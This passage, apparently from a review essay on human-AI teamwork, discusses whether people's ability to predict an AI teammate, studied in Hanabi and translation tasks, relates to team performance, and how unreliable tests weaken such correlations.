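In the cooperative card game Hanabi, two players try to build five colored piles of cards, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. They can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all of the partner's cards of one color or one number. Players can't override each other's moves, so understanding a partner's habits helps in another way, by letting a player work out why the partner chose a particular hint.

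Agents that train only with copies of themselves often develop private conventions. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists published scores for several agents. One averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 3.0 with unfamiliar agents. Another also scored 24.0 with its copy, but 9.2 with people. The studies used different procedures, but differences this large suggest that partners who can't interpret each other do badly.

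Siu and colleagues then had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. SmartBot followed human-written rules. Other-Play had learned the game through a form of reinforcement learning meant to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners. After each game, players rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and at the end they said which agent they had understood better.

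Players preferred SmartBot on nearly all of the survey's measures, which covered trust, how easy the agent was to understand, and overall preference. But their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .71). Their ratings of how well the team had played correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), and their ratings of their own play and the agent's were not significantly related to it.

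Siu and colleagues measured whether players felt they understood the agent, not whether they could predict its moves. SmartBot uses conventions that are common among human players, so it may simply have seemed familiar. A prediction test could have asked players what hint the agent would give next, or which of their cards it was prompting them to play.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a follow-up with 241 people, found that the team's score was not the best predictor of how people felt about an AI teammate either. People can enjoy playing with an agent for reasons that have little to do with the score.

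### Recent studies

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure people's predictions of an agent separately from their results with it. Han and colleagues come close, but like Bansal and colleagues, they infer people's mental models from their rewards. They also use regret, which is the best reward a participant could have earned minus the reward they did earn. Regret fell over the task for participants with intermediate or fluent French, but rose for those with only basic French.

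In one study, some participants saw highlights on likely errors in the translation, and others saw a transcript of the French speech. The highlights led to more correct answers, but people relied on them too much and so learned less about the translator than those who saw the transcript. The mental model therefore needs a separate measure, because a team can do well when the interface points out the errors, even if the person can't foresee any.

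Better understanding can also go with worse results. In Rismani and colleagues' study, letter-writers who knew more about how their assistant worked left more errors in their letters.

In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied a person working with two AI agents. When the agents had incompatible models, they conflicted and the whole team did worse. A person working with more than one agent may have to know which one to believe as well as when each one fails. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI errors, which suggests that few researchers have followed up the Marvin experiment.

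*Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) measured both prediction accuracy and team performance, but with human partners. Students who worked together on a programming course estimated how their partners used AI. Their estimates were moderately accurate, but much less so once the researchers accounted for students assuming that their partners were like themselves. The own-answer baseline corrects for the same problem in prediction tests. Teams whose members misjudged each other's AI use early in the project tended to perform worse, and better agreement later did not seem to make up for it. The study doesn't show whether the misjudgments caused the poorer results, because teams that communicated badly would probably have had both.

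### Is the link weak, or are the tests?

Researchers who believe that mental models matter can argue that weak results come from weak tests. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that researchers can only measure what they think to ask about. Studies of human teams, which have had longer to develop their methods, tend to find a link between mental models and performance. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, for example, teams performed better when their members had similar ideas about the task and the team. Teams with accurate ideas about the task also performed better, although some other studies found only a marginal effect of accuracy.

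Unreliable tests do make a real link look weaker. A standard formula in statistics gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the team score)

Reliability here is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't due to luck. Suppose the true correlation between prediction and teamwork is 0.5, but a short prediction test has a reliability of 0.5 and the team score has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3. A study would need about 85 people to have a good chance of detecting it, and a study with 30 people would miss it about two times in three.

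A test may also measure beliefs that aren't the ones that matter most for teamwork. The Minecraft players may have needed to know when the planks would be ready more than they needed to know the agent's next action. In Hanabi, interpreting a hint the same way probably matters more than being able to describe the other player's strategy. The review of shared mental models gives the example of people passing each other on the right in a hallway. Either side would work, as long as everyone expects the same one.

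This reply has some merit, but it can excuse any disappointing result, since a researcher can always say that asking a different question would have revealed the link. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide in advance which predictions a task requires, and then test how well the people who do the task make them.

Researchers could have each quiz player answer 100 questions alone, predict the agent's failures on another 100, and then play 100 more with the agent, choosing each time whether to accept its answer. They could use the first two parts to estimate the score each player should reach with the agent, as in the table of flagged questions. Players who predict well but know no more than the agent should gain nothing. If players who predict well and also know the subject still score below their estimate, they probably aren't using what they know, as Buçinca and colleagues suspect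 of people who skip the explanations.
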